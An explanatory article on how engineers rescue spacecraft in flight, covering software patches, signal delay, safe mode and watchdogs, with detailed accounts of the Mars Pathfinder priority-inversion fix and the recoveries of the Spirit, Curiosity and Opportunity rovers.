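# Recovering Space Missions After Launch: Patches, Workarounds and Servicing

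## What can still be changed on a spacecraft after launch?

Spacecraft recovery means rescuing a mission after a fault appears in flight. Engineers on Earth do nearly all of it by radio. They diagnose the fault from data the craft transmits, then send new commands, new software or a new plan. In a few cases, astronauts have flown to the craft and repaired it. Recoveries have saved or extended missions to Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, as well as the Hubble and Kepler space telescopes and the two Voyager probes, which NASA launched in 1977 and still operates. Other attempts failed, and a few destroyed the spacecraft.

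Engineers sometimes need to change a spacecraft after launch because most space missions are one-shot, meaning they fly a single craft that nobody can bring back, rehearse in its real environment or cheaply repeat. Vacuum chambers can imitate some of that environment for days or weeks at a time, but no laboratory can combine years of weightlessness, radiation and uneven heating. Morgan explains in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* that a craft's sunlit surfaces overheat while its shaded ones become extremely cold, and that the strain can warp or break parts. Some faults therefore appear only after launch.

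### Phases with and without time for correction

Some phases of a one-shot mission leave much more room for error than others. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions, defines a mission-critical event in its current design rules as one that could cause the loss of the mission if it does not happen properly and on time (JPL, 2025). Its examples are orbit insertion (usually an engine burn that slows the craft enough for a planet's gravity to capture it) and entry, descent and landing. An ordinary course correction qualifies only if it cannot wait. A single flyby of a planet or moon is also a one-time opportunity, since the craft cannot turn round and try again. JPL adds that satellites in Earth orbit generally have no mission-critical events apart from the launch sequence.

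Engineers have much more time to deal with problems during cruise between planets, in orbit or on a planet's surface, because a coasting craft keeps coasting, an orbiter keeps orbiting and a parked rover stays where it is. If the craft has power and stays within its temperature limits, they can spend days or weeks on a problem. They must still fix or accept a fault that appears in cruise before the craft arrives.

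### Four levels of change

The smallest change is a command or a new value for a parameter, which is a number that the onboard software uses, such as the temperature at which a heater switches on. Switching to a spare radio or computer also takes only a command, if the craft has a spare. On its larger missions, JPL requires that operators be able to adjust onboard fault detection settings easily in flight, without restarting the computer, because engineers always end up tuning them to the craft's actual performance. A small change can still do great harm, so JPL wants teams to review and test updates to critical parameters as rigorously as a full software update.

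Engineers can also change a spacecraft's software after launch if the craft has memory that the ground can rewrite. A change to software or parameters sent by radio is called a patch. In *Basics of Space Flight*, NASA describes a central computer that reserves part of its memory for command sequences and programs sent from Earth. NASA's *Links to Software Design Principles* calls for flight software that the ground can modify by command and that is designed to prevent unwanted modifications. A patch can change how the craft operates anything its computer controls, which on a modern spacecraft is nearly everything that moves, heats or transmits, but it cannot repair a cracked part.

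Engineers can also use a workaround, which leaves the fault in place and changes what the mission does. They might point the craft differently, reorder its activities, process its data in another way or fly another route. A new route uses propellant, which mission planners measure as delta-V, the total change in velocity that the remaining propellant can give the craft.

The last level is servicing, a visit by astronauts or a robotic craft to repair, replace or move hardware. It is the only way to replace a broken part that has no spare aboard, and so far it has happened only in Earth orbit, on a few satellites.

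### The round-trip light time

Commands, patches and new flight plans all travel by radio, at the speed of light. The round-trip light time is the time that a signal takes to reach the craft and for the reply to return:

t = 2d / c

Here d is the distance to the craft and c is the speed of light, about 299,792 kilometres per second. For a satellite 400 kilometres overhead, t is 800 / 299,792, or about 0.0027 seconds. NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?* puts Mars between 3 and 22 light-minutes away, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits, so the round trip takes 6 to 44 minutes. Jupiter orbits at about 5.2 times Earth's distance from the Sun, so if both orbits are treated as circles, the gap between the planets varies from 4.2 to 6.2 times that distance. Sunlight takes about 8 minutes 20 seconds to reach Earth, so a signal to Jupiter takes between 35 and 52 minutes each way. *1 light-day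 from Earth!* (Gohd, 2026) reported that Voyager 1 reached a distance of one light-day on 18 November 2026.

| Where the craft is | Distance from Earth | Round-trip light time | What the delay allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | about 400 km, when overhead | about 0.003 seconds | Live control whenever an antenna has contact |
| Mars | 3 to 22 light-minutes | 6 to 44 minutes | Several exchanges in a working day, but no live steering |
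| Jupiter | about 35 to 52 light-minutes | about 70 to 103 minutes | A few exchanges a day; the craft must run long sequences alone |
| Voyager 1 | 25.9 billion km, or one light-day | 48 hours | One question and answer every two days |

These figures are minimums. A satellite in low orbit passes over any one ground station in about ten minutes, so unless a relay satellite fills the gaps, waiting for the next pass adds far more delay than the signal's travel time. Planetary missions share a few large antennas and have to book time on them. People must then work out what the data mean, and for a strange fault this can easily take longer than the signal takes to travel, even at Jupiter's distance.

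During a mission-critical event, the signal delay can be too long for engineers on Earth to correct a fault. A landing on Mars takes about seven minutes from the top of the atmosphere to the ground. Even with Mars at its closest, a correction from Earth could arrive no sooner than six minutes after the fault. Usually the planets are far enough apart that the craft has landed or crashed before Earth receives the signal that the descent has begun. Equipment can fail just as quickly outside such events. Morgan gives the example of a valve that fails to close after the craft has pressurised its fuel tanks. On Cassini, a Saturn orbiter whose signals took well over an hour to reach Earth, the pressure could have become catastrophic before the first warning arrived.

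### Fault protection, safe mode and watchdogs

Spacecraft carry fault protection, onboard software and hardware that detect trouble and act without waiting for Earth. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) recommends building in an automatic response only where it is not practical for controllers to respond themselves, or where the craft needs action within two weeks. It leaves other faults to controllers, who also diagnose every fault and return the craft to normal operation afterwards.

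Cassini carried a countdown timer to protect against losing contact with Earth. The timer was usually set to several days, and every command that arrived reset it. If a mistaken command switched off the radio receiver, controllers could not send a correction, because the craft could not receive it. With no commands arriving, the timer would reach zero and the software would start what engineers call the command-loss response.

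The response begins by putting the craft into safe mode, a minimal state that preserves its power, temperature and radio link until controllers can act. The software stops the current sequence of activities, turns off nonessential equipment, points the craft in a direction that keeps its temperature safe, and switches to a low-gain antenna, which has a wide beam and needs no precise pointing. It then waits 15 hours to give controllers time to make contact. If no command arrives, it starts swapping radio units for their spares, pausing five to seven hours between steps, and finally swaps the main computer. Then the cycle starts again. The first command to get through stops the process and leaves the craft in whatever configuration worked.

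The software takes these steps without identifying the cause. The same steps would deal with a failed receiver, a badly aimed antenna or an error in a stored sequence. They would also run if the controllers forgot to send anything for a week, which is one reason JPL asks that a false alarm be able to trigger a craft's fault responses without harming it. To keep false alarms rare, designers often make a monitor count several bad readings in a row before it triggers a response.

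A watchdog is a countdown timer for the computer. Working software must reset it regularly or complete an expected task on time. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and the computer restarts. A restart clears many temporary faults, but lasting ones remain. NASA's *Software Engineering Handbook* therefore describes software that records failed starts and tries a more limited start each time, down to a minimal one in which the craft can do little more than receive commands and send data.

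Entering safe mode halfway through a landing would be a disaster. JPL's 1995 practice normally puts the safety of the craft first, but during critical events it gives priority to finishing the event. The software deals with the fault if it can and then continues the sequence. After a fault in a quiet period, it does not resume a cancelled sequence.

### What a remote repair needs

A repair by radio depends first on the command path, the antenna, receiver, decoder and computer that receive and carry out commands from Earth. JPL's 1995 practice for safe mode therefore puts safe hardware first, then the ability to receive, then the ability to transmit. If a spacecraft can receive but not transmit, engineers may still be able to rescue it by sending commands without getting a reply. If it can transmit but not receive, they can only monitor it unless its own fault protection restores the link.

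They also need the fault to show up in telemetry, the measurements that the craft sends home. Morgan describes operations teams comparing hundreds of telemetry items with archived data and design documents to find a cause, since an alarm alone gives little help. Under JPL's 1995 practice, the craft should store enough data to reconstruct the order in which monitors and responses acted, and the responses must not overwrite those data. JPL's 2025 rules also prohibit recovery commands until teams fully understand what happened, because a hasty command could do more harm than the fault.

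Waiting this long is possible only if the spacecraft can stay in its safe state. JPL gives 14 days as a typical duration, based on the time between ground contacts, and notes that one missed contact should not be an emergency.

Repairs also need spare resources. A patch needs free memory and processor time, and a new route needs propellant. Under JPL's rules, projects should keep part of their margins in power, memory, computing capacity and delta-V unused at launch, to solve problems that come up later. The temptation to use them earlier must be strong, since the mass of spare propellant could have gone to instruments.

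The remaining tool is a testbed on Earth, a copy of the flight computer or of the whole craft, on which engineers reproduce the fault and try the fix before they send it. JPL's principle that teams should fly a system only within the bounds they have already tested applies to a patch as much as to the original software. Without a testbed, engineers have to try a patch for the first time on the only craft they have.

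### Verification and recoverability

Verification is the work of showing, before launch, that a system meets its requirements. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* lists four methods: testing the product and measuring what it does, analysing it with mathematical models, inspecting it, and demonstrating it in use. NASA treats validation separately, as checking whether the product will do what its users intended in the place where they will use it. A spacecraft can meet all its written requirements and still fail because they left out something it needed.

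End-to-end tests are the best defence against that. They run the whole chain, from input to final output, under conditions as close to the mission's as engineers can make them. NASA wants the final test to use the actual flight hardware in its flight configuration "if possible". For a planetary mission this often isn't fully possible, because engineers can't reproduce another planet or several hundred million kilometres of space on Earth.

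Recoverability is the chance that a fault which appears in flight can be detected, understood and corrected before the mission is lost. Call it r, and let q be the chance that a serious fault gets past verification and appears in flight. The chance of losing the mission to such a fault is then

q × (1 − r)

If q is 20%, the risk of loss is 20% with no recoverability and 5% when r is 75%. From there, either halving q or raising r to 87.5% would cut the risk to 2.5%. In theory, then, a project could test less and rely on repair.

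The trade is harder in real missions because r varies. It can be high in cruise and close to zero during a landing. It also depends on the kind of fault, and design errors are awkward because JPL does not intend fault protection as a remedy for them, even though they are the faults that verification can miss. JPL does want a "safety-net" for surprises, which responds to symptoms such as lost commands, low power or extreme temperature, whatever their cause. That may get a badly designed craft into safe mode, but getting it out depends on the people on the ground.

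The safe mode, timers and spare units work in flight only if engineers got them right before launch, so NASA Goddard's flight rules cover safe mode and end-to-end testing side by side. JPL's 1995 practice records "numerous instances" in which a system with a backup failed to switch over when the primary unit stopped working, and concludes that a systematic search of the design could have predicted the failure.

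## How was Mars Pathfinder's resetting computer fixed from Earth?

Mars Pathfinder was a JPL lander that reached Mars on 4 July 1997 with a small rover, Sojourner. About a week later the lander's computer began restarting itself, and each restart cancelled the rest of that day's work. Engineers reproduced the fault in a laboratory on Earth, traced it to one setting in the operating system, and sent a patch to change it. *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997) is the most reliable account. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, explained the fault step by step after a second-hand version had spread by email.

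### New software on the way to Mars

Pathfinder's engineers kept testing and rewriting its software after launch in December 1996. When the craft was about 64 million kilometres from Earth, the Mars Pathfinder project announced changes to the landing and surface software to correct bugs found since launch. The new landing software handled noise and radar outages better, according to the project's chief engineer, Manning, in *Pathfinder's Mars Landing*. The rover had its own computer, and by mid-June controllers had updated the rover's software too (Sirota and Stone, 1997).

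The lander kept the old software in memory alongside the new version, which caused a scare on landing day. Half an hour before Pathfinder was due to enter the atmosphere, controllers expected telemetry to show some propulsion valves closing, but it showed them staying open. The valves mattered little in themselves, but the old software had behaved in much the same way, so the team suspected that the craft had started up with the wrong version.

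Controllers could still order a reboot, but the command would take eleven minutes to arrive, so they had barely ten minutes to decide. Nobody wanted to restart the computer just before entry if the right software version was already running. They had no time to check, because the craft did not routinely transmit its version number, and a request and reply would have taken 22 minutes.

Reeves and the mission manager, Richard Cook, both thought of Jordan Kaplan at the same moment. Kaplan, a team member, had died in a plane crash that April, and his colleagues had put his name in the filler text that the software used to pad incomplete blocks of data. Only the new version of the software contained his name. Cook ran to the office of another engineer, Jesse Wright, who decoded the filler and found the name, so the team left the computer alone. Pathfinder landed safely.

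### Tasks, priorities and locks

The lander had one main processor, running at about 22 MHz, that controlled everything from the radio to the camera. Its software was made up of many programs, called tasks, which took turns on the processor. VxWorks, an operating system made by Wind River, decided which task ran next.

VxWorks scheduled tasks by priority. Engineers give each task a rank, and when a higher-ranked task becomes ready to run, VxWorks pauses any lower-ranked task that is running. This pausing, called preemption, lets urgent work, such as steering during a landing, go ahead of work that can wait, such as compressing a picture.

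Tasks also share data. If one task reads a list while another is halfway through changing it, the first may read garbled data. A lock, which Reeves calls by its technical name, mutual exclusion semaphore, prevents this. A task takes the lock before it uses the list and releases the lock afterwards, and any other task that needs the list must wait until then.

A high-priority task may therefore have to wait for a low-priority one. This is usually harmless, because the low-priority task needs the lock only briefly. But a medium-priority task that doesn't need the lock can preempt the low-priority task while it holds the lock. The high-priority task must then wait for the low-priority task, which cannot run until the medium-priority task stops. This is called priority inversion, and it can last as long as medium-priority tasks have work to do.

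### The missed deadline

A 1553 bus, a type of shared data cable, connected the lander's computer to the thrusters, valves and navigation sensors used in cruise, and to the lander's accelerometers, radar altimeter and weather instrument (ASI/MET). JPL had taken the bus hardware from the Cassini project, and it came with a fixed schedule of eight 125-millisecond cycles a second.

Two tasks managed the bus. One, bc_sched, set up the transfers for the next cycle, and the other, bc_dist, collected the current cycle's data and distributed them to the rest of the software. Apart from one task belonging to VxWorks, bc_sched had the highest priority, followed by the task that controlled entry and landing, and then bc_dist. The weather task was near the bottom. In every cycle, each bus task checked that the other had finished, which served as a watchdog with a deadline of less than an eighth of a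 second. If bc_dist had not finished by the time bc_sched started, the software reset the computer.

Most tasks read bus data from a double buffer, two memory areas, one of which can be filled while the other is read. Only the weather task received its data through a pipe, a message queue supplied by VxWorks, and it waited for messages with another VxWorks service, select(). select() keeps a list of the pipes on which tasks are waiting and protects the list with a lock. bc_dist needed the same lock to send data through the pipe.

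The timeline below follows Reeves's order of events. The 125-millisecond cycle is real, but the times within it are invented for illustration because Reeves's diagram is not to scale.

| Time in cycle | Normal cycle | Cycle that ends in a reset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The bus starts the transfers that bc_sched set up in the previous cycle | The same |
| 30 ms | Lower-priority tasks run | The weather task takes the lock |
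| 31 ms | Lower-priority tasks run | A medium-priority task preempts the weather task, which needs 1 ms more to release the lock |
| 50 ms | The transfers end and bc_dist starts | The same |
| 55 ms | bc_dist sends the weather data | bc_dist needs the lock and has to wait; medium-priority tasks run again |
| 75 ms | bc_dist finishes | bc_dist is still waiting |
| 110 ms | bc_sched finds bc_dist finished and sets up the next cycle | bc_sched finds bc_dist unfinished, and the computer resets |
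| 125 ms | The next cycle starts | The computer is restarting |

In the right-hand column, bc_dist misses its deadline because the weather task still has one millisecond of work to do. Reeves says the weather task was releasing the lock when the other tasks preempted it.

Each reset restarted all the hardware and software and postponed the activities that controllers had commanded for that day until the next. Reeves says that the craft kept the data it had already collected, because its memory survived as long as the power stayed on. This contradicts the popular account, in which each reset destroyed data.

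The computer first reset on about 11 July 1997. According to Associated Press' *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break*, it reset early on Monday, 14 July, for the second time in just over three days. A trade magazine report, McHale (1997), *NASA tackles Pathfinder software glitch*, also dates the resets to mid-July. The introduction to Woehr (1999), *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves*, puts the first resets on 27 September, which is far too late, since McHale's report appeared on 1 September. Woehr may have confused the resets with the loss of contact that ended the mission that autumn. The computer reset three times before officials believed they had solved the problem, according to Aviation Week's *Pathfinder Team*.

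Reeves notes that a typical cycle had idle time, and the computer missed the deadline because of the order in which the tasks ran. The fault appeared only when the medium-priority tasks were busy, so a JPL spokeswoman was partly right when she compared it at the time to a personal computer with too many things to do at once. As a workaround, controllers decided to schedule activities one after another. This would have made the fault less likely, since fewer tasks would compete with the weather task, but it slowed the mission.

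### Reproducing the fault on Earth

The team used a duplicate system in the laboratory to repeatedly run the activities that had preceded the resets on Mars. The flight software included a recorder that logged events inside VxWorks, such as messages sent through pipes and calls to select(). David Cummings, a JPL engineer, had built it to find an earlier bug, and Lisa Stanley of Wind River had extended it. The recorder wrote to a fixed block of memory, replacing the oldest entries with new ones. When bc_sched detected a missed deadline, it stopped the recorder and printed the contents, so the log always covered the moments just before the failure.

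The printout was too long to send from Mars, so the recorder was useful only on the ground. JPL left it in the flight software anyway because the team wanted to fly the same software it had tested. The engineers could therefore look for the fault without altering the program, which might have changed the timing that caused it.

The fault appeared in the laboratory in less than 18 hours, and Reeves, in *Priority Inversion* (1999), says the team had also diagnosed it and identified the most likely fix by then. Once the engineers had a log of the failure, he says, the priority inversion was obvious. Jones's earlier email, *Mars Rover Experience with Threads* (1997), reports a talk by David Wilner, Wind River's chief technical officer. In that account, the reset finally occurred early one morning, after all but one of the engineers had gone home. Jones and Reeves agree that nobody could have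 found the cause without a detailed record of what the tasks were doing.

### Turning on priority inheritance

The fix is priority inheritance. When a high-priority task has to wait for a lock, the operating system temporarily raises the task holding the lock to the same priority. The holder can then run ahead of the medium-priority tasks, and it returns to its original priority once it releases the lock. Lui Sha, Ragunathan Rajkumar and John Lehoczky published the method in 1990, and Jones reports that all three were in the audience for Wilner's talk.

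In the example above, bc_dist would still find at 55 milliseconds that the lock was taken. The weather task would then inherit bc_dist's priority, run for one millisecond and release the lock. bc_dist would finish at 76 milliseconds instead of 75, with 34 milliseconds to spare before bc_sched checked on it. Inheritance limits the wait to the time the weather task needs to finish with the lock.

VxWorks already offered inheritance as an option for each lock. Wind River had left it off in select() to make the service faster. The company stored this setting in a global variable, a value that applies throughout the program, but had not documented it, so customers who hadn't studied the VxWorks source code might not know it existed.

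According to Jones, JPL's engineers decided against priority inheritance because the bus task was too urgent to spend extra time on it. Reeves denies that anyone made such a decision. His team had turned on inheritance for similar locks elsewhere in the flight software and, he says, "just missed" this one, which was inside a commercial product. His explanation fits the mechanism better, since the lock belonged to select(), not to code JPL had written.

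Changing the variable was simple, but it affected much more than the lock that had caused the resets. VxWorks would create every later select() lock with inheritance on, and the team had no easy way to limit the change to one pipe. Wind River's engineers analysed whether the change would slow the computer or alter how select() behaved. They expected almost no loss of speed, and no change in behaviour as long as only one task ever waited on any given pipe or device, which was true on Pathfinder. JPL analysed and tested the effect on the rest of the software, found no harm, and tested the system extensively before sending the change to Mars.

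### How the patch reached the lander

The most familiar version of the story also comes from Jones, who says JPL had luckily left a debugging tool switched on. The tool was an interpreter in VxWorks that can run short pieces of code in the C programming language as soon as someone types them in. According to Jones, JPL sent up a short program that changed the variables for this lock and two others from "false" to "true".

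Reeves says that the team did not use the interpreter for this repair, although it worked on the spacecraft and they found it useful throughout the mission. Instead, they compared the software on board with the corrected copy on Earth and transmitted only the differences. A special program on the lander, with many built-in checks, then applied the differences to the onboard copy. Reeves's description of the setting gives another reason to doubt that the team used the interpreter. VxWorks reads the variable when it creates a lock, so changing it in a running system would not alter an existing lock.

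Reeves also explains that the error arose when Wilner asked him about the fault before the talk and he answered incorrectly from memory because he couldn't find his notes. Other brief descriptions are less precise. McHale reported that engineers had raised the weather task's priority and adjusted others, which sounds like a permanent reordering, but priority inheritance raises the priority only while another task is waiting for the lock.

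The lander stored two copies of its control software, and engineers on Earth could rewrite either one. According to Woehr, the team kept one of the originals while patching, so the computer would always have a clean version to start from. A bad patch could therefore have caused a delay without necessarily ending the mission.

Reeves gives no date for the upload. The Los Angeles Times' *Pathfinder's Communication Mishaps Halted* (1997) mentions new software sent up by 22 July, but links it to radio contact, so it may have been a different change. By 1 September NASA believed it had solved the problem. The lander worked for about three times as long as planned, according to JPL's *Mars Pathfinder Winds Down After Phenomenal Mission* (1997).

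### The resets seen before landing

The team had seen the fault before Pathfinder landed. Jones says that one or two resets occurred during months of testing before the flight, and that the engineers blamed a hardware glitch, which he calls a natural form of denial. Reeves agrees that his team saw the problem "before landing", which could include tests run during the cruise, but denies that they dismissed it. He says they tried to reproduce it and failed, gave priority to the entry and landing software, where a failure could have destroyed the mission, and then ran out of time.

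They could not repeat it because it happened only when the weather instrument was collecting data while the medium-priority tasks were heavily loaded. Before launch, the team had tested only up to the data rates it thought were the best possible. The radio link from Mars exceeded those rates, so the lander sent more data and did more science, and the medium-priority tasks had more work. McHale quotes another JPL engineer, Lloyd Keith, as saying that the team had tested all the tasks at high rates, but not all at once.

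Reeves's main defence is that the team knew what a reset would do. The craft was built to restart and carry on, and the team had tested it through several consecutive resets during atmospheric descent. If its radio receiver had failed at landing, the lander could still have carried out a 60-day mission by itself, including releasing the rover. The software could also resume an interrupted activity after a reset, but the team did not use that feature until later in the mission, which is why the July resets lost the team so much working time.

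Reeves was defending his own decision, but the result supports him, since the resets delayed the work and did no lasting harm. Still, until the team knew the cause, it could not be sure that the fault would always end in a clean restart. The team accepted an unexplained fault partly because it trusted the spacecraft to recover, which bears on whether in-flight repair weakens testing. Restarting also helps much less when the fault recurs during startup, as it did on the Spirit rover in 2004.

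## How was the Spirit rover recovered when its computer kept restarting?

Spirit, one of two identical rovers that JPL landed on Mars in January 2004, stopped sending usable data on 21 January, its 18th sol (Martian day). Its computer had run out of working memory and restarted, and every restart used up the memory again. Engineers regained control three sols later by commanding the computer to start without its main file system, and Spirit returned to science on sol 33. The fullest account is *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* by Glenn Reeves, who worked on the rovers' software, and Tracy Neilson, who led the work on their fault protection.

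### Three sols of scattered signals

Spirit's computer and receiver switched off at night to save power and came on at set times to communicate. The rover could send data straight to Earth through a steerable high-gain antenna or a fixed low-gain one, or use a separate radio to relay data through two orbiters.

On sol 18 a high-gain session began at 9:00 local time, but the signal vanished at 9:16, 14 minutes early. The team blamed bad weather at the ground station in Canberra. At 12:45 Spirit sent a "beep" as planned, a short tone without data that controllers can order to check that a command has arrived. The next high-gain session and a relay session through the Odyssey orbiter both failed. The relay antenna needs no pointing, so a badly aimed antenna could not explain both failures.

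Early on sol 19 an orbiter picked up 2 minutes 20 seconds of filler code from Spirit, so the rover's radio was on but no data were reaching the radio. That afternoon Spirit answered with a beep, but only to a command sent at 7.8125 bits per second, the rate that fault protection selects after a major fault. A single restart does not change the rate, so something else had happened since the previous afternoon.

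On sol 20, Spirit sent a ten-minute signal at 10 bits per second, enough for at most 750 bytes, with one garbled packet. In Spaceflight Now's *Reconstructing Spirit's hopeful road to recovery* (2004), mission manager Jennifer Trosper recalled that the packet appeared to come from the year 2053. In the next session, Spirit sent the same packet over and over. A full session around midday then showed that the computer had restarted 77 times, by Trosper's count. The electronics were warm and the battery was low, which meant that Spirit had probably stayed on all night.

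The team ordered Spirit to shut down and, 50 minutes later, asked it for a beep, which it could send only if it was still awake. Spirit sent the beep, so the shutdown had failed. Commands to cancel the overnight relay sessions also failed because Earth had already set below the Martian horizon, so the team had the orbiters' radio beacons turned off to keep Spirit from answering them.

During the night the battery ran so low that protective hardware in its charger disconnected it, which finally switched off the electronics. The mission clock drew its power directly from the battery and kept running. Sunlight on the solar panels woke the rover at 8:57 on sol 21. (Trosper's early account places some of these events a sol later. Reeves and Neilson wrote after the team had recovered the recorded data, so the dates here are theirs.)

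### Starting without the file system

By then the engineers thought a damaged copy of the software was unlikely to be the problem, because the computer loaded alternate copies on successive restarts. The sessions that worked carried live measurements but never recorded ones, which the rover kept in flash memory, a type that holds its contents without power. According to Trosper, the lead software architect had a hunch that the trouble began when the software mounted the flash file system, meaning that it read the directories and made the files available.

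JPL had built in a command for such a case. Hardware receives the command and sets a bit in a register, and the software checks this bit as it starts. If the bit is set, the software starts in what engineers called crippled mode. It leaves the flash file system alone and creates a small, empty one under the same name in working memory, so that the rest of the software runs as usual.

The team sent the command repeatedly from 8:30 to 11:08 on sol 21, then ordered a restart. The software started normally. At 12:20 controllers told Spirit to shut down for 24 hours, and this time it did not respond to two requests for a beep. Opportunity, the second rover, was due to land within 12 hours.

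The register lost its contents whenever the power went off, so the computer started in its faulty state each morning and controllers had to send the command again.

### Why each restart reproduced the fault

Spirit had 256 megabytes of flash memory and 128 megabytes of working memory, or RAM, which loses its contents without power. Only a little over 4 megabytes of the RAM were normally free. The Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory* compared the rover to an underpowered home PC and counted more than 130 restarts.

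The file system occupied 224 megabytes of the flash. For speed, a file library supplied with the commercial operating system kept in RAM a map of every directory. The map began with 256 kilobytes, and each time it filled up, the library took another 256 kilobytes from the free memory, so sixteen such steps would use 4 megabytes.

The map grew with the number of files, whatever their size, and deleting files did not shrink it. When the rover deleted a file, the library only changed the first letter of the file's name to a special code. This let a new file reuse the entry, but the entry stayed in the map. A directory that had once held 1,000 files and now held 100 still needed RAM for 1,000.

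Two wrong settings made this dangerous. The first let the file library take more memory without any upper limit. The second was in the library that allocates free memory. When it could not meet a request, it should have refused, so that one file operation failed. Instead, it suspended the task that had asked. The result was a loop:

1. The software starts, mounts the file system and rebuilds the map from the directories in flash, which uses up the free memory.
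2. A task tries to create a file, and the map needs more room.
3. No memory is left, so the memory library suspends the task.
4. A monitor that looks for suspended tasks finds this one and orders a restart.
5. The restart clears the RAM but leaves the directories in flash unchanged, so the next start builds the same map.

During startup, the software waited before restarting, to give controllers time to act. It waited 15 minutes, then another 15, then an hour, and repeated this pattern, which comes to 48 restarts a day.

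The suspended task also held a lock on the file system, which it could not release because it would never run again. On Pathfinder, the lock had been released, but too late. The restarts and the lock together explained the strange signals.

| What the team saw | Cause |
|---|---|
| The signal stopped early on sol 18 | A test of an instrument's mirror created many small files, and the memory ran out |
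| Beeps got through while full sessions failed | A full session created a summary file; a beep did not |
| The command rate changed | The restart erased the record of where the high-gain antenna was pointing, so fault protection cancelled the next session and switched to the emergency rate |
| An orbiter received only filler code | A restart came before any data reached the radio |
| The same packet arrived repeatedly | The task that prepares packets was waiting for the lock, and the transmitter repeated the last one |
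| Spirit would not switch off | The shutdown software was waiting for the lock, with no time limit |

Reeves and Neilson call the library's treatment of deleted files the root cause. NASA's *MER Spirit Flash Memory Anomaly* (2004) gives the settings as the cause. Soon after the repair, Reeves also told Rayl (2004), in *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*, that he thought the bug was the failure to limit how much memory the system could take. The settings seem to explain the loop better, since Reeves and Neilson agree that a fixed limit would have prevented it. The library's flaw explains why the memory ran out so early in the mission.

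Leftover files also contributed. JPL had replaced the rover's software during the flight to Mars, and the old version's directories were still in flash memory. *The trouble with Rover is revealed* (Wilson, 2004) cites JPL engineer Roger Klemm, who said that controllers had sent a two-part program on sol 15 to delete them. Only one part arrived. The team scheduled the other for sol 19, but the first restart came on sol 18.

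### Deleting the files and erasing the flash

In crippled mode, the engineers could not see the files they wanted to examine. They developed ways to trace the tasks and to read the flash without mounting it, working over a link that Reeves compared to the slowest dial-up service. Each sol they also tested theories and commands on a testbed. Spaceflight Now's *Thousands of files deleted on Spirit to fix computer trouble* (2004) reports that by the end of January a scan had shown that mounting the file system required more RAM than was available.

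On sol 27 the team deleted the leftover files together with their directories, because deleting the files alone would have freed no RAM. Klemm put the number at about a thousand files, while Spaceflight Now reported thousands. Spirit then started normally with its file system, but the failed writes and restarts had corrupted some data, so the team decided to erase the flash and build a new file system.

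Erasing the flash memory was risky because, as Greco and Snyder explain in *Operational Modification of the Mars Exploration Rovers Flight Software*, each of the two stored copies of the flight software lay partly in it. The engineers were also still slightly worried that the flash hardware was at fault. On sol 32 they copied the software into RAM as a backup and erased the flash in small sections. The sequence they used checked both stored copies after each section and would have stopped at any error. The rover then restarted in normal mode and formatted the flash memory.

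In April JPL installed software that removed the entries for deleted files at each start. It also put the computer into crippled mode automatically after repeated restarts and limited how long the shutdown software would wait for the file system. JPL left out the most obvious correction, a fixed limit on the map, because nobody knew how the library would behave at that limit, and testing it would have delayed the other improvements on a rover with a limited life. Controllers instead monitored the free memory and had orders to stop all activities if it fell to 800 kilobytes.

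### Preparation and missed evidence

Reeves and Neilson write that the mission might well have been lost without crippled mode, an idea that came from Pathfinder. It also helped that the delays between restarts gave the rover time to receive commands and that the charger disconnected the battery before it drained completely. JPL had also made the rover responsible for starting communication, so engineers could tell from the time and rate of a signal which fault response had run, even when the data were useless. None of these features required anyone to predict a memory shortage. The later corrections were possible because, as Greco and Snyder say, JPL had designed the software from the outset to be changed during the mission.

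Reeves and Neilson believe that only a rehearsal of more than 11 sols would have exposed the fault, and that the three-year schedule from concept to launch left no room for one. JPL's rehearsals produced fewer and less varied files than the real mission. Reeves told Rayl that the team had tested up to the largest number of files it thought the rover would ever produce. The team did not know that deleted files counted too.

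But a longer rehearsal may not have been necessary. Data from one rehearsal showed free memory falling, but nobody analysed them until after the failure. Spirit also sent measurements of its free memory during the flight, in a format that the usual analysis tools did not read. Some of the programmers knew that the file library could take extra memory and planned to study this before settling the library's configuration. They never finished because no test had failed and they had more urgent work.

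Testing the library by itself would probably have revealed the problem. Engineers could have created a few thousand files in many directories, deleted them and checked whether the free memory recovered. They could not fully test the surface software before launch, because JPL did not install that version until December 2003, but they could have tested the library without it. JPL already prohibited its own programmers from requesting free memory after startup, but it did not enforce the rule on the commercial code.

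### Curiosity's second computer

Curiosity, a larger rover that landed in August 2012, had a related failure on sol 200, in February 2013. Errors in its flash memory caused several software tasks to hang, and the computer could not switch off to let the batteries recharge. A watchdog should have restarted it, but the software kept resetting the watchdog's timers. The rover would have run out of power in three to six days.

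Curiosity carried two computers, and a hardware command could transfer control from one to the other without using the flight software. Controllers sent the command within 16 hours of the first error message. JPL announced the change on 28 February in *Computer Swap on Curiosity Rover* and expected science to be suspended for several days. But on Spirit, software still had to start and read the bit that the hardware had set.

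The second computer also made diagnosis much easier, because engineers could power the failed one and read its fault history without running its flight software. They traced the errors to a single memory chip, which probably had a bad connection or an early defect, and found that software errors had made the problem worse. The chip had gone through only about 50 erasures, though such parts should last for 100,000. In March, JPL's *Curiosity Rover's Recovery Moving Forward* reported that many of the affected memory locations could store data again. The team isolated the bad flash and returned the computer to service with half its storage.

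The spare was not fully independent, since it had the same software and the same type of flash. In 2018 it stopped storing science data, and JPL switched back to the first computer, according to R&D World. In 2019 a storage chip failed, and JPL had to switch again. *Building a lifeboat* (Byrne, Quade and colleagues, 2022) describes the 19 months the team spent writing, testing and sending software to make the failed computer usable as a backup. The new software moved the file systems to a chip 1.5% of the size of the old one (Peper, Byrne and Holloway, 2021, *R-Hope*).

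### Opportunity's unexplained errors

Opportunity outlasted its planned three months by years, and in 2011 it began to have occasional errors when writing to flash memory. *Getting back on the road* (Sosland, Seibert and colleagues, 2015) reports that the errors increased in 2013, subsided, and returned in mid-2014 with more and more restarts. The team used lessons from Spirit to reformat the flash memory, but the errors came back.

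After another reformatting failed in December 2014, the team ran Opportunity without flash memory (JPL, *Opportunity Working in No-Flash Mode for Now*, 2014). The rover could still drive and do science, but it kept its data in RAM and could not store anything overnight, so it sent each day's data to Earth before switching off.

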